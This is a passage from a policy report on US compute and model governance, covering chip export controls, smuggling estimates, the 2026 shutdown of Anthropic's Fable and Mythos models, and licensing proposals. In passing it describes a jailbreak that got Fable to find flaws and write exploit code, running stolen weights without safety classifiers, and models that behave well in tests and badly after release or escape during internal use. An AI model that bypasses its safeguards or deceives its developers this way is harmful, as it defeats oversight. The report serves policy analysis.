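| Sale | Chip companies can refuse buyers, and officials can refuse a licence | Licences required for China, with case-by-case review for some chips |
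| Cloud rental | Data centres can refuse customers | Licences and identity checks for many data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies |
| After the sale | Officials could act against an owner whose chip has moved | No general requirement for location checks; bills only |

### American chip controls since October 2022

The American attempt to keep the best AI chips from China is the main real test of whether a government can withhold compute. The United States is trying to keep an edge over a rival rather than prevent a takeover, and American companies can still buy as many chips as they can afford. In the terms used earlier, this is a selective limit, but a limit on everyone would need much the same licences, inspections and customer checks.

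The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the first broad rule on 7 October 2022, covering advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. A year later BIS tightened the controls with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and a companion rule on equipment, and it clarified both in April 2024. Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to a subsidiary elsewhere. BIS reminded exporters of this in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

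Nvidia responded to the controls by designing a weaker chip, the H20, that it could legally sell to China. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20 too. It lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) recounts.

In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a far wider rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have sorted every country into tiers for chip licences and controlled the weights of some advanced models. Industry and American allies objected, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

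The largest loosening came in January 2026. President Trump had announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could ship its H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to "approved customers" in China (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, 2026). The Commerce Department's new rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), took effect on 15 January. Officials had previously applied a presumption of denial, refusing an application unless they had a strong reason to grant it. The new rule replaced this with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips.

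To qualify, a chip must have a "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. The rule also sets conditions on each sale:

- The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the quantity shipped to customers for use in the United States.
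- An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips in the United States before export.
- The buyer must check who its own customers are, and the exporter must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

The presumption of denial still applies to more powerful chips. It also applies to Chinese companies' data centres outside China, so a Chinese company is more likely to get a licence for H200s in Shanghai than for the same chips in Malaysia.

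The US government also stood to collect money from the trade. On 14 January Trump imposed a 25% duty on imports of similar chips, with an exception for those that help build up American industry, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States for laboratory testing before they go to China, so the duty can apply to them.

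*Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* compares possible sales of 700,000 to 900,000 H200s, or their equivalent, with estimates of Huawei's entire 2026 output, which average 390,000 H200-equivalents. Full use of the new policy could have given China about twice as much new compute as Huawei, its leading domestic supplier. But *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reports that White House adviser David Sacks said China was "rejecting" the H200. In April, Epoch AI was still unsure how much the policy change had affected legal shipments.

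### Renting instead of buying

For most of this period, Chinese companies could legally rent advanced chips that they could not buy. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the cloud was not an export, because no hardware or controlled software was transferred. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains this history. A data centre in Southeast Asia could therefore rent Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, provided that neither the customer nor the use was subject to sanctions or other restrictions.

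Renting chips through the cloud was potentially a bigger gap than smuggling. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that of about 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025, around 9 million were available to rent commercially. To compare different chips in H100-equivalents, analysts divide each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. The 9 million is the size of the market open to Chinese companies, not the amount they rented, but it is several times the compute inside China.

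BIS narrowed the gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 570 chips at the January rule's ceiling of 21,000 TPP each, or roughly 760 H100s. A frontier training run may take tens of thousands of chips, so the rule should cover any single rental large enough for one.

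An operator might try to stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's work between sites. The rule partly addresses this by counting data centres as one if they are "linked", meaning that they share work and data as a single system. It may not stop a customer from renting 500 chips from each of twenty unconnected operators, though training one large model across them would be slow and awkward.

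The rule depends on the nationality of a cloud customer's parent company, which a shell company can hide, so providers need to check customers' identities. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify their end users, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The rule also requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Many sales to American-owned companies in these countries are exempt.

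The rule limits cloud access through the supply of chips and still does not treat the access itself as an export. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", a threat that matters only to operators who want more American chips. A bill by Representative Michael Lawler would extend export law to remote access. By mid-November, it had passed the House but not the Senate. The BIS rule also formally abolished most of the 2025 diffusion framework, including its control on model weights.

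The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that served Chinese customers from Southeast Asia and was suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Associated Press reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to the company, and Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Treasury and the National Security Council eventually wrote the new rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). If Trump's account is right, officials had the legal power to act but chose for a time not to use it, a problem that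 better detection would not have solved.

### Location checks on the chip

A licence records where a chip should go, but officials have few ways to check where it is a year later. With an on-chip location check, the chip would reply to signals from trusted servers in known places. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply reaches the server within 10 milliseconds of its signal, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres. If the server is in Malaysia, this would rule out mainland China. A cryptographic key inside the chip would prevent another machine from replying in its place.

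A chip that stopped responding would also give officials a reason to inspect. This would be much better than relying on paper records, since, as Barnett points out, smuggled chips often leave none. But the check cannot reveal who is using a chip remotely, and it would not cover millions of older chips unless their makers can add it through a software update. A skilled enough smuggler might also extract the key.

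In late 2026, location checks on chips were still only proposed in American law. The Chip Security Act would require them, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, supports it. The Associated Press listed chip tracking among the bills before the Senate in November. In *AI Chip Smuggling*, BISI expected chip companies to resist because building the checks into their products would be expensive and complex.

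### How many chips smugglers get through

Estimates of AI chip smuggling into China have risen steeply. The think tank CNAS (the Center for a New American Security) guessed that smugglers would bring in only hundreds of controlled chips in 2023, or plausibly a few thousand (CNAS (2023)). In June 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for CNAS that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand may have reached China in 2024, with a central estimate of about 140,000 (CNAS, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025)).

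For part of their evidence, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips (CNAS working paper, 2025). Listings that gave the seller's stock averaged around 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for separate cards. Together the listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though Grunewald and Fist warn that the data are patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate, and two sellers can advertise the same chips.

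Epoch AI's later estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China covers 2024 and 2025 and combines two methods. The first starts with the chips that indictments and journalists describe as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It gave a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the likely number of sellers in China by the likely volume per seller, and gave a median of about 700,000. A weighted blend of the two gave 660,000.

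The next table compares Epoch AI's figures with earlier ones. The earlier figure for 2024 is from CNAS, and the others are from Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk. All are in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Period | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
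| Both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because an error in the CNAS method could affect all three estimates. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI modelled its Chinese side on the CNAS method. The export side relies heavily on two cases, involving Megaspeed and the server maker Supermicro, which account for about nine-tenths of the alleged chips. The evidence in Megaspeed's case is that it imported at least 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI also had to guess what share of smuggling comes to light. Its median was 25%, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and its range was 10% to 80%.

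Trade statistics offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling along this route alone. A gap this large in server trade through Malaysia is hard to explain by bookkeeping alone, although customs figures for the same trade often differ for innocent reasons.

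Whether 660,000 chips is a lot depends on the purpose of the limit. They are only about 3% of the world's AI compute, so controls meant to keep a rival's total well below America's can still work despite this much leakage. But they would be about a third of all the compute in China, comparable to what the American developer xAI had at the end of 2025, and many times what Barnett thinks one frontier training run may need. Most of these chips probably went to many separate buyers, in orders of a few hundred or a few thousand, and nobody could use them together. Still, a limit meant to prevent a takeover has to stop every dangerous project, and this leak could supply several.

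### What the controls have changed

Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there. Epoch AI derives these shares from customs records and estimates of domestic production. It also estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It is hard to tell how much of this gap the controls caused, because nobody can observe what China would have bought without them.

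Prices are the best evidence that the controls have had some effect. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which buyers would have no reason to pay if they could order the same chips legally. The H20, the legal substitute, was also expensive for its speed. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the April 2025 ban, with the combined speed of about 220,000 H100s, or around $82,000 per H100 equivalent. In one smuggling case that Epoch AI lists, 5,600 actual H100s had a manufacturer's price of $140 million, or $25,000 each. This comparison exaggerates the extra cost, because the H20's fast memory makes it better at running models than its raw speed suggests. Even so, the controls seem to have made training considerably more expensive in China.

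But China would have had less compute than America even without the controls, because American companies have more money to spend on AI. The six leading Chinese AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI, and China has about 14% of America's compute. Based on revenue alone, one might have expected a gap of about this size, so it is implausible that the controls explain all of it. They may still have contributed, since a shortage of chips also holds down revenue, and companies such as Alibaba can pay for chips with money from their other businesses.

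Another cause is China's own policy, which kept out chips that the US government was willing to let Nvidia sell. China restricted the H20 in 2025 and appeared reluctant to take the H200 in 2026. Poor software also holds back Chinese alternatives. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes how Nvidia chips have a mature software system called CUDA, while developers who use Chinese chips face bugs, thin documentation and instability.

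The effect on Chinese models appears smaller than the effect on Chinese hardware. Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that the nearest Chinese company would need about six months to catch up. By Epoch AI's count, new AI computing capacity worldwide has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, a sevenfold gap in compute corresponds to about two years of growth. If a country's total compute alone determined how good its models were, China's would be about two years behind rather than six months.

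Several factors may explain the difference. The best Chinese developers can concentrate their chips on a few models and rent more abroad. They also benefit from better algorithms, which reduce the compute a model needs, and from distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. The controls may still have kept Chinese developers from catching up. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites the chief executive of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, as saying that chip controls are the biggest barrier to Chinese progress. The fund campaigns for stricter controls and has reason to quote this, but it is also an awkward thing for a Chinese executive to say. The controls seem to have raised costs and probably lengthened the lag, but nobody has separated their effect from those of money, talent and Chinese policy.

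The lag matters for takeover risk mainly if American developers use it to work on safety. But the controls do not make them slow down, and the government that imposed the controls presented them as a way to win.

### Whether the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Critics argue that the controls will eventually defeat themselves by strengthening China's own chipmakers. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them. When they cannot, they have to buy from Huawei and other domestic firms, which gives those firms customers, income and the experience they need to fix their software. Sastry and colleagues list this kind of decoupling among the risks of controlling compute. In the worst case, China builds a complete supply chain of its own, and the United States can no longer limit its access to chips.

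So far, Chinese output gives this argument little support. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and without foreign memory that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028. Huawei plans large improvements by 2030, but Nvidia's output is growing too. The Ascend 910C has about 60% of the performance of an H100, and Huawei does not expect to release a chip close to the H200 until the end of 2027. Barnett adds that new ways of making chips have taken decades to mature.

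Refusing to sell China chips increases demand for Chinese ones, but refusing to sell it lithography machines and memory limits how many chips Chinese companies can make. A government worried about encouraging a competitor could therefore sell chips while withholding the equipment, and the January 2026 rule moved some way in that direction. Selling chips would immediately give China a large amount of compute, however, and might not make it much more dependent on American chips, since Beijing had begun to turn them away while they were on offer.

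China probably would not have stayed dependent even without the broad controls of 2022. The United States had already restricted exports to Huawei in 2019, and Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the supply of semiconductors. Any Chinese government would have reason to reduce that exposure. The controls have probably made the effort more urgent but harder to carry out.

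In the long run, restricting China's access to chips could be a bigger setback for those who want a limit on everyone than for those who want only to stay ahead of China. Tracking new chips is feasible now because few factories make them. If rivalry leads China to build a separate supply chain designed to be free of foreign influence, inspectors under any future joint agreement would have to monitor two supply chains, and China would have to let them into the one it built for its own security.

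## Models: who may hold, release or use them

Limits on chips do little to restrict the use of models that already exist, because a few chips are enough to run one. To keep a finished model from someone, a government or company has to control the model itself.

People can have access to a model in three ways. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model and alter it without asking permission. Someone who uses it through a service sends requests over the internet and gets answers back, while the weights stay on the company's computers. A rival developer can also distill the model by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them.

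| Kind of access | What it gives | How to limit it | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the weights | Full control, including the power to remove safeguards | Security against theft; a licence or ban for publishing | No, once others have copies |
| Using a service | Answers, within the company's safeguards | Staged release; identity checks; a licence before release | Yes |
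| Learning from outputs | Some of the model's abilities, in a new model | Terms of use; monitoring; closing accounts | Only for future answers |

### Why nobody can take back published weights

A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A company can make theft harder by keeping few copies, letting few employees reach them, and limiting how fast data can leave its research computers. At one megabyte a second, a terabyte takes almost twelve days to copy out, which gives security staff time to notice. The limit is less useful on computers that serve the public, where ordinary answers add up to heavy traffic, and it doesn't stop an employee from copying the weights onto a drive. If Christiano is right that unsophisticated intruders recently gained access to the work on algorithms at OpenAI and Anthropic, a determined state could probably get at the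 weights too.

Some developers deliberately publish their models' weights for anyone to download. They can later delete their own download page, but not the copies on other people's computers. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of the weights once they publish them, and argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

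When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to restrict its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company was able to switch both off for every customer. The two are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and goes only to trusted partners who defend computer networks.

One of Fable's main safeguards is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block anything that looks like help with a cyberattack. Anthropic sets them to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who gets slightly past them still gets nothing dangerous. But the classifiers are separate from the model's weights, so someone who stole the weights could run the model without them, and could also retrain it to stop refusing.

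Publishing a model is riskier than withholding it. A company that withholds a safe model deprives the world of some benefits for a while, but it can still publish later. If it publishes a dangerous one, nobody can correct the mistake, even if the danger comes to light only months afterwards. Barten argues that publishing also raises the number of actors who might cause a takeover, because everyone who downloads the weights can modify them.

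### Staged release by the companies

In a staged release, a company gives a new model to a small group first and to others later. Anthropic did this with Mythos, announced in early April 2026. Through Project Glasswing, it let selected partners use the model to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a comparable model. In testing, an early version found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to AI Law Wiki's *White House Opposes Anthropic Mythos* (2026). OpenAI set up a similar group, Daybreak, for its cybersecurity model.

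At first the companies chose their own partners. But on 30 April the Trump administration told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to give Mythos to about 70 more organisations, according to AI Law Wiki, which cites reports by Bloomberg and *The Wall Street Journal*.

When one company stages the release of a model, defenders have a head start only until a rival releases a similar one. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), and Chinese developers were racing to catch up. By then the White House was considering an executive order that would cover every American developer.

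### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a voluntary process with these steps:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
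3. A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners", who get the model early.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to the other trusted partners, so the public might wait considerably longer. News reports often described the 30 days as a review before public release.

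The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. This is weaker than a ban on licensing. Another section preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws, and the Commerce Department used such authority ten days later.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also describes a continuing shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as alignment with human values, to security.

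That shift limits how much the order can do about takeover. Its tests measure cyber capabilities, which would help an AI attempt a takeover, but not whether a model deceives its developers or has aims of its own. The review also concerns release, so a developer can train a model and use it internally without giving it to any partner. Barten and Martin worry that an AI could break out at that stage.

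### What the government ordered from Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its partners on 9 June. On 12 June the US government directed it to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the directive as a legal order under export controls. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department.

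The directive did not bar Americans from using the models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so the company switched the models off for everyone, for eighteen days in Fable's case.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and make it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same flaws. It also found that every model it tested could produce the exploit. If Anthropic was right, the order kept foreigners from an ability they could get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the department's letter gave no specific evidence against it.

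On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised to give the government early access to major new models and their safeguards, warn it promptly about serious bypasses, and provide staff and compute for joint research.

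### What the government asked of OpenAI

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

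OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, says that the company started with a limited preview "at their request", for partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that there were around 20 companies and that the government had approved them. O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) also described them as approved by the administration. OpenAI's statement says only that the government was told who was participating, and leaves open whether officials could reject a partner.

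OpenAI cooperated but objected to making this the long-term default, arguing that it kept the best tools from defenders and other users who needed them. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model further. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites a source who said on 7 July that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. OpenAI released the model widely two days later. A White House official rejected the term "green light", saying that "no such permission is required or granted."

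| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | An order: the company needed an export licence | A request |
| Who made it | The Commerce Department | Two White House offices |
| When | Three days after release | Before release |
| What it covered | All foreign nationals, anywhere | Everyone outside a small group of partners |
| What the company did | Switched both models off for everyone | Gave about 20 companies a preview |
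| When it ended | 30 June, after partial relief for Mythos on 26 June | 9 July |

Only the order bound the company, but for about two weeks the order and the request had much the same effect on the public.

### Who chooses the trusted partners

On 17 July, CNBC reported that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the latest frontier models, citing two people familiar with the matter (reprinted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). According to Quartz (2026), a new programme called Gold Eagle would require companies to get Washington's approval before bringing partners into a launch, which left the future of Glasswing and Daybreak in doubt. The White House denied that it approved releases and said that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". In *The White House is now deciding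 who gets access*, Constantin (2026) compared this denial with the account from CNBC's sources but could not determine which was correct.

The White House's denial and CNBC's report may conflict less than they seem to, because the White House was describing the law and CNBC's sources were describing practice. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had good reason to agree because the government had just forced a rival's models off the market.

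Much of this remains unclear because the White House will not publish its voluntary framework for evaluating AI models. On 3 August an official confirmed that the administration had finished the framework but did not describe its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The next day OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met at the White House. Fortune (2026) reported that those present agreed to the arrangement, but that the public would not learn which models it covered, what the thresholds were, or who the trusted partners were. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details.

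The framework was still secret in September, when the campaign group Protect Democracy was suing for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It remained unpublished in mid-October. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports that companies have been competing for trusted-partner status without knowing how to qualify.

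Part of this secrecy is easy to defend, because a published cyber test would show attackers what the government fears most, and developers might train their models to score below the threshold. These reasons apply much less to the criteria for partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the government's standards institute publish those criteria. The paper also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and judges whether a model meets it, and recommends bringing in outside assessors from federally funded research centres.

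### Whether this amounts to licensing

Under a licensing system, a company needs permission to proceed, and a regulator can punish it for proceeding without permission. The June executive order does not create such a system, because it names no penalty for developers who ignore it. The order to Anthropic, however, required the company to obtain an export licence before any foreigner could use two named models.

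The export power also backs the voluntary system. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, warned at a House hearing in July that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread if its developer ignored the process in the June order. S&P Global (2026) also reports that Kessler testified that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through interagency review because such letters do not need it.

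Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, which seems a fair description of how developers experience it. But developers lack what a licensing system normally provides, such as published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the order relies on broad executive discretion and is an attempt to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

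Discretion's one advantage for reducing takeover risk is speed. The Commerce Department acted within three days of a launch, far less time than a new rule would have taken. But officials can drop a discretionary limit just as quickly, and under Barten's argument limits should last as long as the danger does.

### Whether using a model is an export

The legal basis for the order to Anthropic is uncertain. Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has regularly sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, but applying one to an AI service was new.

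American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether Anthropic releases any technology when it answers a foreigner's prompt. The user never sees the model's weights, source code or design. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

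Commerce could reply that access amounts to release because distillation lets users extract a model's abilities from its answers. The essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules expressly exclude that version from deemed exports. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction doesn't make running software a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make using a model one.

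The argument for controls is stronger for the weights themselves. According to the essay, foreign employees who work with them directly probably receive controlled technology. But the export control list has no entry for weights now that the diffusion rule is gone. BIS still declines to treat remote access to chips as an export, which suggests it is wary of the theory its letter to Anthropic seemed to require.

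The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the requirement a week later, so the court may never have to decide whether it was lawful.

Licensing open-weight models would also raise a free-speech problem, because publishing weights looks more like speech than selling a service does. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. In *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models. Open-weight releases, which nobody can reverse, may therefore be the hardest for American law to prevent.

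### Four proposals for a power to block models

Congress could settle much of the uncertainty about services by passing a law. Anthropic itself supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The disagreement is over how strong that power should be and who should bear the burden of proof.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. On 16 October, Politico published a fourth proposal, a confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) describes the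 draft's terms.

| Proposal | Power over models | Other provisions |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan's revised version) | The government can block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Evaluations by the new regulator |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | The government can block dangerous models and limit how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside AI companies; liability for harm to third parties from a model's unintended actions |
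| Anthropic's leaked draft | The government can block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Evaluators need no licence; the law overrides some state laws |

The MONITOR Act is the clearest case of licensing. If the regulator does nothing, the model stays unreleased, so the developer has to show why it should be released. Under Anthropic's draft, the developer can release a model unless the government wins in court. The choice between these defaults matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it usually is with alignment. If a model behaved well in tests and badly afterwards, officials would have little evidence to show a judge beforehand, and proof of an imminent catastrophe might arrive too late to be useful.

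Fable 5 illustrates the difference. Under the MONITOR Act, Anthropic would have needed approval before 9 June, and the government could have raised any worry about safeguards before hundreds of millions of people had the model. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have had to persuade a court that the bypass threatened catastrophe. If weaker models could do the same things, as Anthropic reported, the government would probably have lost. Supporters of the draft might call this the right result, because the shutdown disrupted a great many users over what looks like a minor flaw.

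The SAFE AI Act would help most against takeover. Its limits on how fast capabilities grow would apply before a model is ready for release, and evaluators inside a company could see systems that outsiders never use. But the bill has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months, half of the three-year period that worries Christiano.

The FRONTIER Act has changed since Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced it on 23 July with backers from both parties. According to Policy Gradients, the original bill would have allowed the suspension of a model's development as well as its deployment, and would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. Transformer reports that none of the three proposals now in Congress would override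 stronger state laws. Anthropic's draft would override some, though the company called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

A regulator using any of these powers would also need a way to judge how serious a weakness is. After the dispute over Fable, Anthropic and its partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, began drafting a common scale for "jailbreaks", the techniques that get past a model's safeguards. The scale rates a technique on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. A regulator would want to check the scores itself, since the companies drafting the scale also sell the models or invest in them.

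### Distillation of American models

A licence to release a model does not stop customers from distilling it, which means training a rival model on its outputs. This can transfer much of the model's ability without anyone stealing its weights.

Distillation can also be cheap. OpenAI charges $30 for each million tokens (words or pieces of words) that GPT-5.6 Sol produces. At that rate, a billion tokens, roughly the text of several thousand books, would cost $30,000, plus a smaller charge for the questions. The distiller still has to choose good questions and pay for training, but almost any AI company could afford the answers.

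On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026). Distillation is a common technique and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as standard practice in talks in July.

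Sources disagree about how much China has gained from distillation. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) quotes an unnamed US official as saying that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have reasons to slant their accounts, since the official was defending American policy and the developers would rather have credit for their own work. If the official is right, distillation weakens export controls on chips, because Chinese developers can benefit from the restricted chips by training on the outputs of US models built with them.

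Companies can look for suspicious patterns across many conversations and close accounts that break their terms. But a distiller's questions can look like any other customer's, and a careful distiller will spread them over many accounts. Identity checks would help, though Anthropic could not tell Americans from foreigners quickly enough to comply with the June order without a shutdown.

The small preview of GPT-5.6 probably kept distillers out more effectively than any terms of use, because about 20 known companies are much easier to watch than the general public. That protection ended when OpenAI released the model widely. A developer that wants many customers has to accept some distillation, so a government can prevent it only by keeping the model from most of those customers.

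### Chinese open-weight models in American companies

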